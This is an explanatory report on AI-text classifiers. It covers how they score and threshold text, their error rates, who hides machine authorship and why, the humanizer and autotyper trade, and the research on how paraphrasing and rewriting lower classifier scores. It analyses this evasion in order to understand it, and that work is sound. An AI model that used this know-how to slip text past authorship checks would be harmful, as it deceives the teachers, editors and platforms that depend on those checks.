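# Disguising machine-written text: who evades AI-text classifiers, what it enables and what it takes

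## What AI-text classifiers do and what it means to evade one

An AI-text classifier, usually sold as an "AI detector", is software that estimates how likely a text is to have been written by a language model. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces prose by predicting one word after another. Demand for classifiers followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when teachers, editors and admissions officers began to receive work that its named author might not have written. The best-known commercial products are Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Evading a classifier means producing or changing machine-written text so that the classifier labels it human-written. How much evasion matters depends on how good the classifiers are and, at least as much, on whether anyone is using one.

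### From score to verdict

A classifier takes a text, normally with no information about its author, and returns a score, usually between 0 (surely human) and 1 (surely machine). Someone has to choose the threshold above which the classifier flags a text, and someone, often a different person, has to decide what consequences a flag has for the writer.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has published an unusually complete account of both choices. In 2026 its track for position papers, which argue for a view, required people to write the final text themselves and use AI only for tasks such as copy-editing. Pangram cuts a paper into windows, by default of 250 to 350 words, and gives each window a probability (NeurIPS, 2026). A window above 0.75 counts as machine-written, and the paper's score is the share of its windows that count. A score of 100% therefore means that every window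 was above 0.75, which can happen even if a person wrote some of the words.

The chairs then added their own thresholds. A score of 0.9 meant rejection without appeal. The threshold was 0.8 for some authors with several submissions or another rejection, and 0.5 for authors who had denied using AI or had declared nothing. The chairs rejected 178 papers this way, 18.4% of all submissions, and said they would reject 123 more unless their authors documented how they had written them.

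Small choices along this chain change the result a lot. With Pangram's default windows, 42.7% of the papers scored 90% or higher. When Pangram scored the same papers in windows of about 100 words, which the chairs adopted as the more cautious option, 12.7% did.

How an institution treats in-between verdicts matters in the same way. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", which may or may not be counted against the writer. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran both products on six years of applications to an American master's programme. The deadline for the 2022 cycle fell one day after ChatGPT came out, so nearly every flag from that year is a mistake. Pangram labelled 0.1% of those essays as AI, or 2.8% when "mixed" is counted as AI.

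### The kinds of classifier

Engineers build a trained classifier by showing a neural network many texts of known origin and adjusting it until its scores separate the human texts from the rest. For Pangram's first version, Emi and Spero (2024) also paired human texts with "synthetic mirrors", machine-written texts that closely match them, so that the network couldn't rely on topic or length to tell them apart. They then searched for human texts that the network wrongly flagged as machine-written and trained it further on those. The weakness of this approach is that the network learns the writing patterns of whatever language models existed when its makers gathered the examples.

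Statistical tests need no such examples. They use a language model's own word probabilities, on the theory that a machine tends to choose words that another machine would find likely. The simplest one, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) used as a baseline, averages the log-probability of each word given the words before it:

(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

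A high average probability suggests that a machine wrote the text. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) lists the better-known related tests, including DetectGPT, which checks how a model's probability for the text changes when the wording is slightly altered, and Binoculars, which compares the scores of two related models. Researchers like these tests because they are open and cheap, but they work poorly on unfamiliar material. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2025) tried seven open research classifiers, some trained and some statistical, on such material. With false alarms held to 1%, the share of machine-written text they caught was as low as 0% in some settings.

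A watermark test uses a secret key to look for a statistical pattern that a model's provider has put into the model's word choices. It can't detect text from a model whose provider never added a watermark.

General-purpose chatbots have recently become another kind of AI-text classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and a plain request to judge its origin. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, while Pangram flagged none. (One of the paper's authors works at Pangram.) OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. An editor with a chatbot subscription can now run a serious check. When critics accused a prize-winning story in the magazine *Granta*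 of being machine-written in May 2026, the magazine asked Claude and was mocked for it. Desai and colleagues think that asking a chatbot would have been reasonable a few months later.

### How to count the errors

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as machine-written, and its false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it passes as human. If s is a text's score and τ is the threshold for flagging it, the false positive rate is Pr(s ≥ τ | human) and the false negative rate is Pr(s < τ | machine). The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 human essays and 200 machine-written ones.

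| Threshold | Human essays flagged | Machine essays passed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 60 | 0.1% | 30% |

Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags on honest writers but lets more machine text through. A teacher can't judge how far to trust a particular flag from the two rates alone, because that also depends on the share of essays that are machine-written. At the 0.5 threshold, 180 of the 190 flags are correct. If the pile had held only 10 machine-written essays and the same number of human-written ones, the same rates would have produced 9 correct flags and 10 false ones.

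AUROC, the third common measure, is the chance that a classifier scores a random machine text above a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing products but misleading about how they perform in use. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), Originality.ai had an AUROC of 0.9999 on passages of fiction by Claude Opus 4. Many of those passages still got low scores, though not as low as the human ones. Across all genres, a threshold of 0.5 missed 37% of that model's text. When Jabarian and Imas fitted the threshold to the fiction, it dropped to 0.0032 and the misses fell to 0.2%. Someone trying to evade a classifier only has to score below the threshold in use, so a near-perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee that evasion is hard.

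Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then compare how much machine-written text each classifier misses under that cap.

### Accuracy when nobody is hiding anything

Vendors advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects their claims, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests on undisguised text come closer to these figures than a sceptic might expect, at least for English prose of a few hundred words.

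Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the machine ones. An older open-source classifier, built on the output of GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages. Very short texts were harder for all the classifiers, and Originality.ai gave no score for some passages under 50 words.

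Newer tests mostly agree. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers, all published before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Pangram missed none of the 297 passages that current models wrote from a short, plain prompt, while GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period expected to contain no machine text.

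The false positive rates look reliable, as long as "mixed" doesn't count as a flag. The false negative rates are much less reliable. One reason is language. In the same web study, Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of the non-English machine text. A bigger reason is the arrival of new models.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal, with no attempt at disguise. Pangram 3.3.2, the version that NeurIPS and Epoch AI used, flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Epoch AI found almost no misses, and the texts probably explain part of the difference, since an abstract is a single short paragraph and these expressed a human author's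 points in a model's words. But the miss rate clearly also depends heavily on the model.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own classifiers, with the false positive rate set at 1%, to test how well they detect a new model's writing before anyone has examples of it. For 18 of 20 new versions, a classifier trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites. It caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, so a writer who happened to use one of those models could evade the classifier without trying to.

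Benchmarks also come with correct answers, which real-world use lacks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes running GPTZero on 500 published articles that Pangram had flagged. GPTZero classified 108 of them as human-written. At least one of the two products was wrong about each of those 108 articles, but there is no way to tell which.

### Where a classifier stands in the way

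An authorship check is any point at which someone refuses, penalises or examines a text because they judge it machine-written. The NeurIPS track is one example. Nakajima and Mizuno note that PNAS Nexus, a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. On its sales page, *AI Detector*, Pangram says that universities and schools use its product, and it displays the logos of Substack, Quora and NewsGuard. In book publishing, authors are changing how they write because of Pangram, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

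Many places that might be expected to use a classifier don't. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned generative AI and made applicants sign a statement to that effect, but it never ran a classifier on their essays. By GPTZero's count, 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one mostly machine-written essay. Ordinary email has no authorship check either, unless the recipient adds one such as Pangram's Gmail integration.

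### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the adversary is, what they want, what they know and can do, and what obstacles they face. For example, if a researcher has a language model write most of a position paper for NeurIPS, the researcher is the adversary and their goal is to get the paper accepted. Disguising the text is only a means to that goal, so they will drop the disguise if they find an easier way to reach it.

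Knowledge covers which classifier the other side runs, its version and threshold, and whether the actor can try it out first. The track's policy didn't name a classifier, and the chairs gave the details in the post that announced the rejections. Such knowledge also goes out of date, as it did when Pangram retired that version at the end of September 2026. But Pangram lets anyone try its product for free, so an outsider can test text on it first.

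An evader's resources are time, money and skill, relative to the number of texts. A researcher can spend a weekend revising one paper by hand, but somebody posting ten thousand product reviews can't spend that long on each.

The next step is the authorship check itself, which may include a person reviewing the flag before anything happens, and the last is the penalty. The researcher loses the paper and, under the track's rules, possibly has their other submissions to it rejected. A spammer may lose only one account out of hundreds. The same error rate can therefore deter one person and not another. If a classifier catches 97% of undisguised machine text, a student with a single essay would be foolish to risk it, but a spammer who posts a hundred messages and loses nothing when some are caught gets about three through without disguising any.

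Calling something evasion also requires knowing what rule the actor is breaking. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas from its prose. A person who takes a model's ideas and writes them up unaided has not evaded a prose classifier, because the wording is human. Light editing is less clear. Some benchmarks count a human text as machine prose after a model has changed about 2% of its words, but Pangram deliberately does not. NeurIPS permitted copy-editing, so a copy-edited text that passes a classifier there is within the rules. In a trial the chairs ran on ten passages, Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses.

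### Fooling a classifier and fooling a reader

Classifiers and people pick up on different things, so a classifier can flag text that fools a human reader. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* cites earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues on text-generation methods that fool human judges and, in doing so, leave traces a machine can find.

Human readers vary widely in how well they spot AI writing. Jabarian and Imas point to research in which people with a lot of experience of AI writing spotted it reliably, though there are too few such people to screen text at scale. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays for signs of AI. Measured against GPTZero's labels, the officers' AUROC was 0.70, which is better than guessing but far short of the commercial products. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating. The officers still gave lower marks to essays they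 believed to be machine-written. In the actual admissions decisions of 2023 and 2024, which human readers made without a classifier, each essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for the rest of the file.

Many people with a reason to hide machine authorship are in a similar position to a scammer posing as a bank. The target of the scam email is deciding whether the bank wrote it, and may not care whether the bank used AI. If no classifier screens the email, evading one adds nothing to the damage. The useful measure is added harm, meaning harm the actor could not have done without the disguise. Added harm can be large only where an authorship check exists, would have caught the undisguised text, and leads to a consequence that matters to the actor.

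## Who hides machine authorship, and why

A student who hides ChatGPT's part in an essay and a propagandist who hides it in a thousand posts may use the same technique, but they face different obstacles. The student has one reader, who can fail them, while the propagandist has thousands, most of whom will never check, and a platform that may be looking for fake accounts rather than machine-written text. Other people use the same tools to disguise text without meaning to cheat anybody.

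### Students and applicants

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay wants the grade without doing the work. The essay has to get past a teacher, who may have a classifier, and a student who is caught faces a misconduct case that can end in a failed course or worse.

Nobody has a good count of how many students do this. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024. About two-thirds had used AI for classwork, the Miami Herald reports, and 9% of those users admitted to cheating with it. People tend to under-report cheating, and the figure is old. Chirikov's unpublished data for 2026 put AI use at 80%, but he didn't ask about cheating again. Not all cheating needs a disguise, either, since a student who has a chatbot solve a maths assignment may have no prose to hide.

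Students have little money, but premium tools cost only $10 to $20 a month, according to the Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). Students may have to disguise more than the prose, though, because many teachers now check a document's version history for large blocks of text that appeared all at once. Vendors responded with autotypers, programs that enter a finished text at a human pace, with invented typos and corrections.

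Applicants for jobs and university places hide machine authorship because they want to seem capable and sincere. The usual penalty for being suspected is an unexplained rejection. Applicants rarely know whether anyone is running a classifier, but admissions officers mark down essays that seem machine-written, so university applicants have a reason to fool human readers even when no classifier is used.

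An applicant who sends machine-written text may not need to disguise it. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants couldn't pick out machine-written self-presentations in professional, hospitality and dating contexts. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and readers have since learned some of the signs, so an applicant today probably has more to hide. But an applicant with only a few short texts to send also has time to rewrite them by hand.

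### Researchers and peer reviewers

Researchers who disguise machine-written text want publications and grants. *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity* (Giray, 2026) attributes the practice to the pressure to publish and to policies that set an arbitrary limit on the percentage of AI text. A researcher facing a limit of, say, 20% may see disguise as a way to comply. The penalty can be severe, as with the 178 rejections at NeurIPS. Researchers are also unusually well equipped to disguise text, because they know the subject, write for a living, and can use a free humanizer made for academic papers.

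Peer reviewers who hide their use of AI usually work unpaid and mainly want to save time. They have to deceive an editor or a conference chair, and the penalty depends on the venue. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors warns that using AI on an unpublished manuscript can breach confidentiality, as Shimabukuro (2026) notes in an overview of humanizers that he wrote with ChatGPT's help. A reviewer who pasted the manuscript into a chatbot may therefore be hiding that as well as how the review was written.

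### Content farms and sellers of fake reviews

A content farm is a website or chain of websites that publishes cheap pages in bulk to draw search traffic and earn advertising money. Its owner cares less about readers than about the search engine that ranks it. Search Engine Journal describes businesses that worry about how machine-written copy will affect their Google rankings and whether LinkedIn will flag it. A content farm's owner fears losing traffic but can open another site.

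Bulk publishers need to disguise text automatically, and StealthGPT, a humanizer company, offers a way to do it. Its website advertises a WordPress plugin that generates or rewrites long posts and saves them as drafts ready to publish. The same site hosts *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (Gherman, 2026), which discusses a rival product's errors.

Sellers of fake reviews want a product to look popular, and they have to get past a marketplace's filters and then its shoppers. Jabarian and Imas list product reviews and coursework as texts that recipients want a human to have written. Teachers want the student's own thinking, but shoppers want the opinion of someone who bought the product, so a fake review is false even if a person typed every word. A marketplace can also check purchase records and account histories, which sellers can't change by rewriting the text. A seller who is caught loses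 a review or an account.

### Scammers and propagandists

Scammers want money or passwords and have to convince victims, who have probably never run a classifier on an email. They still have some reason to disguise machine prose, because victims may become suspicious if they see the dashes that people associate with ChatGPT. But scammers' serious fear is prosecution for fraud, and hiding their use of a chatbot does little to reduce that risk. Their resources range from those of one person with a laptop to those of a criminal business with staff.

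Propagandists working for a state, or for a firm it hires, want to shift opinion or make a view look more popular than it is. They worry about being caught by the platform's security staff and by outside investigators who trace campaigns. If caught, they lose a network of accounts and are publicly exposed, which can ruin a campaign even if no one goes to prison. No other group here has comparable resources. A state can pay native speakers to edit the text, run open-weight models (which anyone can download) on its own machines, and take its time testing the results against commercial classifiers.

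Propagandists can also benefit when a classifier wrongly labels human writing as machine-written. In early 2026, pro-government influencers in Hungary alleged that a machine had written the opposition's campaign document. AFP's fact-checkers report in *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (The Star, 2026) that the influencers' evidence was screenshots from JustDone, an online classifier that also flagged a 1916 Hungarian literary classic as machine-written.

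### The humanizer trade

A humanizer is a tool that rewrites machine-written text so that it passes as human-written. Before such tools existed, evading a classifier took some skill at revising, or at least patience. Now a student or spammer with neither can buy the rewritten text, so their skill matters less in a threat model than it once did.

Researchers have found many of these tools. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examines 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, though all three researchers work for Pangram, which has an obvious interest. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 commercial ones. *Dramaturgies Of Deception* (Roe, Perkins and colleagues), the widest search, catalogues 55 humanizer websites, which may not be 55 different products. The searches differed, so the counts don't measure growth. Undetectable AI, one of the best-known vendors, lets other businesses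 sell its humanizer under their own names, according to Shimabukuro.

Disguising machine-written text costs little. According to Shimabukuro, Undetectable AI's paid plans start at $9.99 a month for 10,000 words. At that rate, a 1,000-word essay costs about a dollar, and ten thousand 50-word reviews cost about $500. QuillBot, a mainstream writing service, rewrites up to 125 words at a time for free and removes the limit for subscribers.

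The size of the customer base is much less clear. Undetectable AI launched in May 2023 and claimed more than 22 million users by March 2026, a figure that *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* lists among vendors' marketing claims. QuillBot's parent company claims more than 30 million monthly users, but that figure covers the whole platform, including a grammar checker and a paraphraser. Nobody audits these numbers, and they don't measure how many people humanized a text in a given month or how many of those people were cheating.

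Undetectable AI also offers a refund if a classifier flags the rewritten text as not human. The company risks little, because the refund covers only the price of the rewrite, perhaps a dollar, even if the student who bought it fails a course.

Companies differ in how openly they advertise these tools for evading classifiers. StealthGPT tells customers they can "beat GPTZero and Turnitin effortlessly" (Turnitin is a plagiarism checker common in universities). The Oman Observer describes TikTok and YouTube videos, some without an advertising label, that show high school and college students how to use humanizers and autotypers. Established companies are more careful. Grammarly says its humanizer isn't meant for bypassing classifiers, but it also lets students scan their work and replace phrases that a classifier might flag. It also sells teachers a tool for examining version histories. George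 Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, finds products sold as "help" more troubling than those sold openly for cheating.

Companies often sell both AI-text classifiers and tools for evading them. Scribbr, for example, offers its *AI Humanizer* alongside a classifier and a plagiarism checker. Writers can use such tools legitimately to check a draft and fix what sounds stilted, but some sites use the combination to defraud customers. AFP's fact-checkers fed human-written texts in four languages to JustDone and two similar sites, TextGuard and Refinely. All three wrongly reported high AI content and then offered to remove it for a fee. JustDone reported "88% AI content" in a human-written news report and charged up to $9.99 to remove it. The sites flagged even nonsense, and two of them appeared to work without an internet connection, which suggests that the scores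 came from a script. JustDone told AFP that its free version uses a lighter model and may be less precise.

Roe and colleagues examined the language of three humanizer sites. The sites didn't mention academic misconduct and presented humanizing as a sensible defence against surveillance and faulty classifiers. They also hinted that universities and corporations endorsed them. This sales pitch lets the companies avoid describing their customers as cheats, and it works partly because some customers really are afraid of faulty classifiers.

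### People with no wish to cheat

It is reasonable to fear a false accusation. Washington State University cancelled its contract for a classifier in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), citing the university's memo, reports that the software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and had probably flagged almost 1,500 wrongly. The second figure is only an estimate based on an assumed false positive rate of 1%. A more solid figure from the memo is that a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible", because the classifier's verdict was the only evidence. All of those students went through a hearing, though some may have cheated.

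Freelance writers have the same problem with less protection. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that writers were losing jobs over false accusations of using AI, and Search Engine Journal describes clients who accept a classifier's score without question. Some writers now change how they write so that their own work won't be mistaken for a machine's. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) studies the reported habit of avoiding words that readers associate with AI.

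How much a humanizer helps students depends on whether they used AI at all. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After a humanizer rewrote them, Pangram flagged one and GPTZero flagged four. For someone who wrote every word and faces one of those two products, paying for a humanizer is worse than doing nothing. But a student can't choose which classifier the teacher uses, and may have learned to be afraid from a site like JustDone.

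The fear is better founded for people who wrote a text and had AI polish it. When the same researchers had a Google model improve the wording of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Humanizing the polished versions lowered both rates to about 3%. The researchers told the model to rewrite the abstract, which goes well beyond the copy-editing that NeurIPS permitted. But many institutions would allow this kind of polishing, so a writer can follow the rules and still be flagged.

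Second-language writers have the most to gain from polishing. In July 2026, Edward Chen reported in *Nature* on the dispute over the humanizer for academic papers. According to Shimabukuro's account of that report, Misha Teplitskiy of the University of Michigan argued that such tools help reduce the disadvantage for scientists who write in a second language. A chemist with good results and clumsy English may only want reviewers to stop commenting on the prose, and may not care about classifiers.

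Other people want privacy. A writer with dyslexia may depend on a chatbot and not want an employer to know about the dyslexia or the chatbot. A whistle-blower may have a model reword a complaint so that colleagues can't recognise the style, and then worry that the recipient will dismiss it as machine-made. Humanizers are a poor choice for them because the vendor may receive the entire text. Shimabukuro warns that many of the smaller sites reveal little about who runs them or how long they keep what users upload.

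### Whether concealment shows intent

How strongly a student's use of a humanizer suggests that they passed off a machine-written essay depends on how many honest students also use one. Take an invented class of 200 in which 20 students hand in machine-written essays and half of those 20 humanize them. If 5% of the 180 honest students also use a humanizer, out of fear or to smooth their English, the class has 10 dishonest users and 9 honest ones. Learning that a student used a humanizer should then raise a teacher's suspicion from 10% to about 53%, which is enough to justify asking questions but not to convict. If 20% of the honest students use one, there are 36 honest users, and the teacher's suspicion should rise only to about 22%.

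How strongly the use of a humanizer suggests cheating depends on how common honest use is, and vendors' user totals don't show that. Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* says people use the tools primarily for cheating, and declines to name any companies for that reason. That may well be true of students, but a large minority could still be using them honestly, and fear of classifiers makes that minority larger. Using a humanizer is weak evidence of cheating by itself, but the evidence is much stronger if, for example, the student also can't explain their own argument.

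A serious counterargument is that intent to cheat is the wrong test. Michael Lauer, who oversaw external grants at the US National Institutes of Health until 2025, told *Nature* that using a humanizer to evade detection would be serious misconduct. Where a journal or funder requires authors to disclose AI use, an author who hides it withholds information the reader is entitled to, whether the motive is laziness or embarrassment about their English. Even Jie Ding, who made the humanizer for academic papers, partly agrees. He told *Nature* that where disclosure is required, the ethical failure lies in the failure to disclose and the intent, not in the editing tool.

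*Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026), a study of how people on Reddit discuss AI, distinguishes deception from inauthenticity. Cheating on coursework involves both. A researcher who discloses that a chatbot rewrote a paper's prose may lose some authenticity but deceives nobody. Hiding the rewriting from a journal that asked about it would be deception, even if every idea in the paper were the researcher's own.

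The disclosure argument holds where there is a clear duty to disclose. It doesn't apply to whistle-blowers, or to freelance writers whose clients scan honestly written copy. Humanizers are AI tools, so even a student who writes an essay unaided and then humanizes it for fear of being falsely flagged has submitted machine-written wording and broken any rule that forbids AI. SFCC Library, a college library, advises teachers to ban humanizers explicitly and define the consequences. An explicit ban at least warns honest students and lets teachers enforce the rule without guessing at motives.

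The table sets out the actors, with those who have no wish to cheat in the last three rows.

| Actor | Motive | Whom or what they must get past | Penalty they fear | Skill and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | A grade without the work | Teacher, classifier, version history | Misconduct case, failed course | Little of either; $10–20 a month is enough |
| Applicant | A job or university place | Hiring or admissions staff, perhaps a classifier | Rejection without explanation | Little money, but few texts to revise |
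| Researcher | Publications and grants | Editors, conference chairs, classifiers | Rejection, misconduct finding | High skill, days to spend on one paper |
| Peer reviewer | Time saved | Editor or conference chair | Depends on the venue | High skill, little wish to spend time |
| Content farm | Advertising income | Search engines | Lost traffic, on a site the owner can replace | Automated tools, very little time per page |
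| Seller of fake reviews | Sales | Marketplace filters, shoppers | Deleted reviews, closed accounts | Automated tools, many accounts |
| Scammer | Money or passwords | The victim, email filters | Prosecution for the fraud | From a lone amateur to a criminal business |
| Propagandist | Influence over opinion | Platform staff, outside investigators | Exposure, loss of a network of accounts | Paid editors, their own models, time to test |
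| Writer who fears a false accusation | Safety from a wrongful flag | A teacher's or client's classifier | Misconduct case, lost work | Usually little money |
| Second-language writer | Fluent prose and a fair reading | Editors, reviewers, classifiers | Rejection, suspicion over permitted help | Often expert in the subject, less so in English |
| Writer who wants privacy | Keeping a disability, identity or method private | Employers, colleagues, recipients | Exposure, retaliation | Varies |

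## How rewriting changes a classifier's verdict, and what tests have measured

Humanizers are meant to lower the score a classifier gives a text, but test results differ sharply on whether they do. In August 2026, researchers reported that Undetectable AI's humanizer got more than 96% of machine-written scientific abstracts past two commercial classifiers. In an October test of 11 humanizers, the same company's product came last. Both results can be right, because a rewrite's success depends on the classifier and the kind of text.

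### Why a rewrite can lower the score

A trained classifier learns which patterns of wording and rhythm were more common in its machine-written examples than in its human ones. No single pattern proves that a machine wrote a text, since people use most of them too. If a rewrite removes enough of these patterns, the text stops resembling the machine examples and its score falls, even if a machine did the rewriting. Statistical tests flag predictable wording, so a rewrite with less predictable words scores lower and can escape detection.

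A rewriting tool also has its own style. If the classifier's makers trained it on output from similar tools, the rewrite only replaces one recognisable style with another. The verdict depends on the style of the finished text, so even a heavily rewritten text can look as suspicious as the original.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the August study, found that abstracts with more long words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher with both Pangram and GPTZero, and that the humanizer reduced both features. Words of ten or more characters fell from about 18% of the text to 14%. But the correlations were only around 0.3, and the researchers don't claim to know how the humanizer works.

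### The best that any classifier could do

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well a classifier could ever do, however clever its design. Their answer depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between machine text and human text. Imagine a list of every possible text s, with the probability M(s) that the machine would write it and the probability H(s) that a person would. TV is half the sum of the differences:

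TV = ½ · Σ |M(s) − H(s)|

It is 0 if the two sources write exactly the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is also the largest possible difference between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that fall into any one group. The texts a classifier flags form such a group, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. At a false positive rate of x, it can catch at most x + TV of the machine texts, up to a limit of 100%. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate, so it can't exceed the area under this ceiling from x = 0 to x = 1, which is the right-hand side of the bound.

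For TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above guessing. For TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even these figures overstate how useful a classifier would be in practice, because a school or journal will tolerate very few false flags. The last column of the table gives the largest share of machine texts that any classifier could catch while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

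| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The mathematics is sound, but people can reasonably dispute how large TV is and whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models get better at imitating people. They can't check this directly because there are far too many possible texts to estimate a probability for each. Instead, they measured TV exactly in an artificial toy language and approximately for the GPT-2 family of models, where they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. But the five groups discard most of the information a classifier uses, so the true distance for GPT-2 is at least as large as the one they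 measured, probably much larger, and needn't shrink at the same rate.

The bound also implies that if a classifier achieves a given AUROC, TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram separated old human abstracts from a Google model's rewrites of them with an AUROC of 0.98, which requires a TV of at least 0.8. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on undisguised text, in a check that included 200 human texts and the output of recent models. So three years of better models haven't brought ordinary machine text into the range where the bound seriously limits detection. One likely reason is that companies train chatbots to be polished and helpful rather than to write like a random person.

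A humanizer that brought the TV between disguised and human text close enough to zero would beat every possible classifier. But it only has to beat the classifier that the teacher or editor is using. A classifier's failure on humanized text is therefore not enough to show that TV is small, and a better classifier might still catch the text.

### Why more text helps the classifier

A month after that paper appeared, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), also at the University of Maryland, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accept the bound but point out that it limits a verdict on one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can usually collect many posts, and small differences add up across them.

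Suppose that a test errs on 40% of posts, human and machine alike, which is about the best that a TV of 0.2 allows. If an investigator runs it on 25 independent posts from one account and takes the majority verdict, the error rate drops to about 15%. With 101 posts it is about 2%. In general, for n independent samples,

TV(n samples) = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

where I, known as the Chernoff information, measures how far apart the two sources are on a single sample, and o(n) stands for a correction that matters less and less as n grows. However small I is, TV approaches 1 with enough samples unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so a humanizer that halves the distance forces the investigator to collect about four times as much text.

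The argument assumes that the samples are independent and share one author. Real posts often repeat each other's topic and phrasing, so each new post adds less evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to this case and find that the required number of samples rises but stays finite. Mixed authorship is harder to handle, because if a person writes half the posts and a model writes the other half, neither of the two hypotheses under test is true.

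Their experiments, mostly on GPT-2 and other old models, are better evidence that more text makes detection easier than of how much easier it gets. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on one passage to 0.97 on pairs of passages. Under the usual bell-curve model of scores, a second passage should lift 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of an older OpenAI classifier by about 15%, but it still did better on longer paraphrased passages than on shorter ones.

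Short texts are hard to judge. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) cut documents to 50 words and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of full-length human texts. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of the statistical test DetectGPT, then caught 32% of the machine texts, down from 72%. RADAR, which its makers trained to withstand paraphrasing, caught 74%, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Binoculars' performance held steady at every length. A platform that can examine an account's whole history is therefore much better placed to detect machine-written text than a shopper looking at one review.

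### When paraphrasing backfires

The early alarm about evasion came largely from tests in which a paraphrasing model with no special training in evasion defeated the classifiers of 2023. Newer results are more mixed. Shill and Nandi ran nine research classifiers on texts that DIPPER, a standard research paraphraser, had rewritten once. For five of the nine, AUROC rose, meaning that paraphrased machine texts ranked above human texts more often than the originals had. But all nine caught fewer of the paraphrased texts than of the originals at a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows four of the nine classifiers.

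| Classifier | AUROC, before → after paraphrase | Machine texts caught, before → after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 → 0.935 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (one of three versions) | 0.828 → 0.913 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.874 → 0.857 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| Average log-probability | 0.752 → 0.693 | 21% → 6% | 0% |

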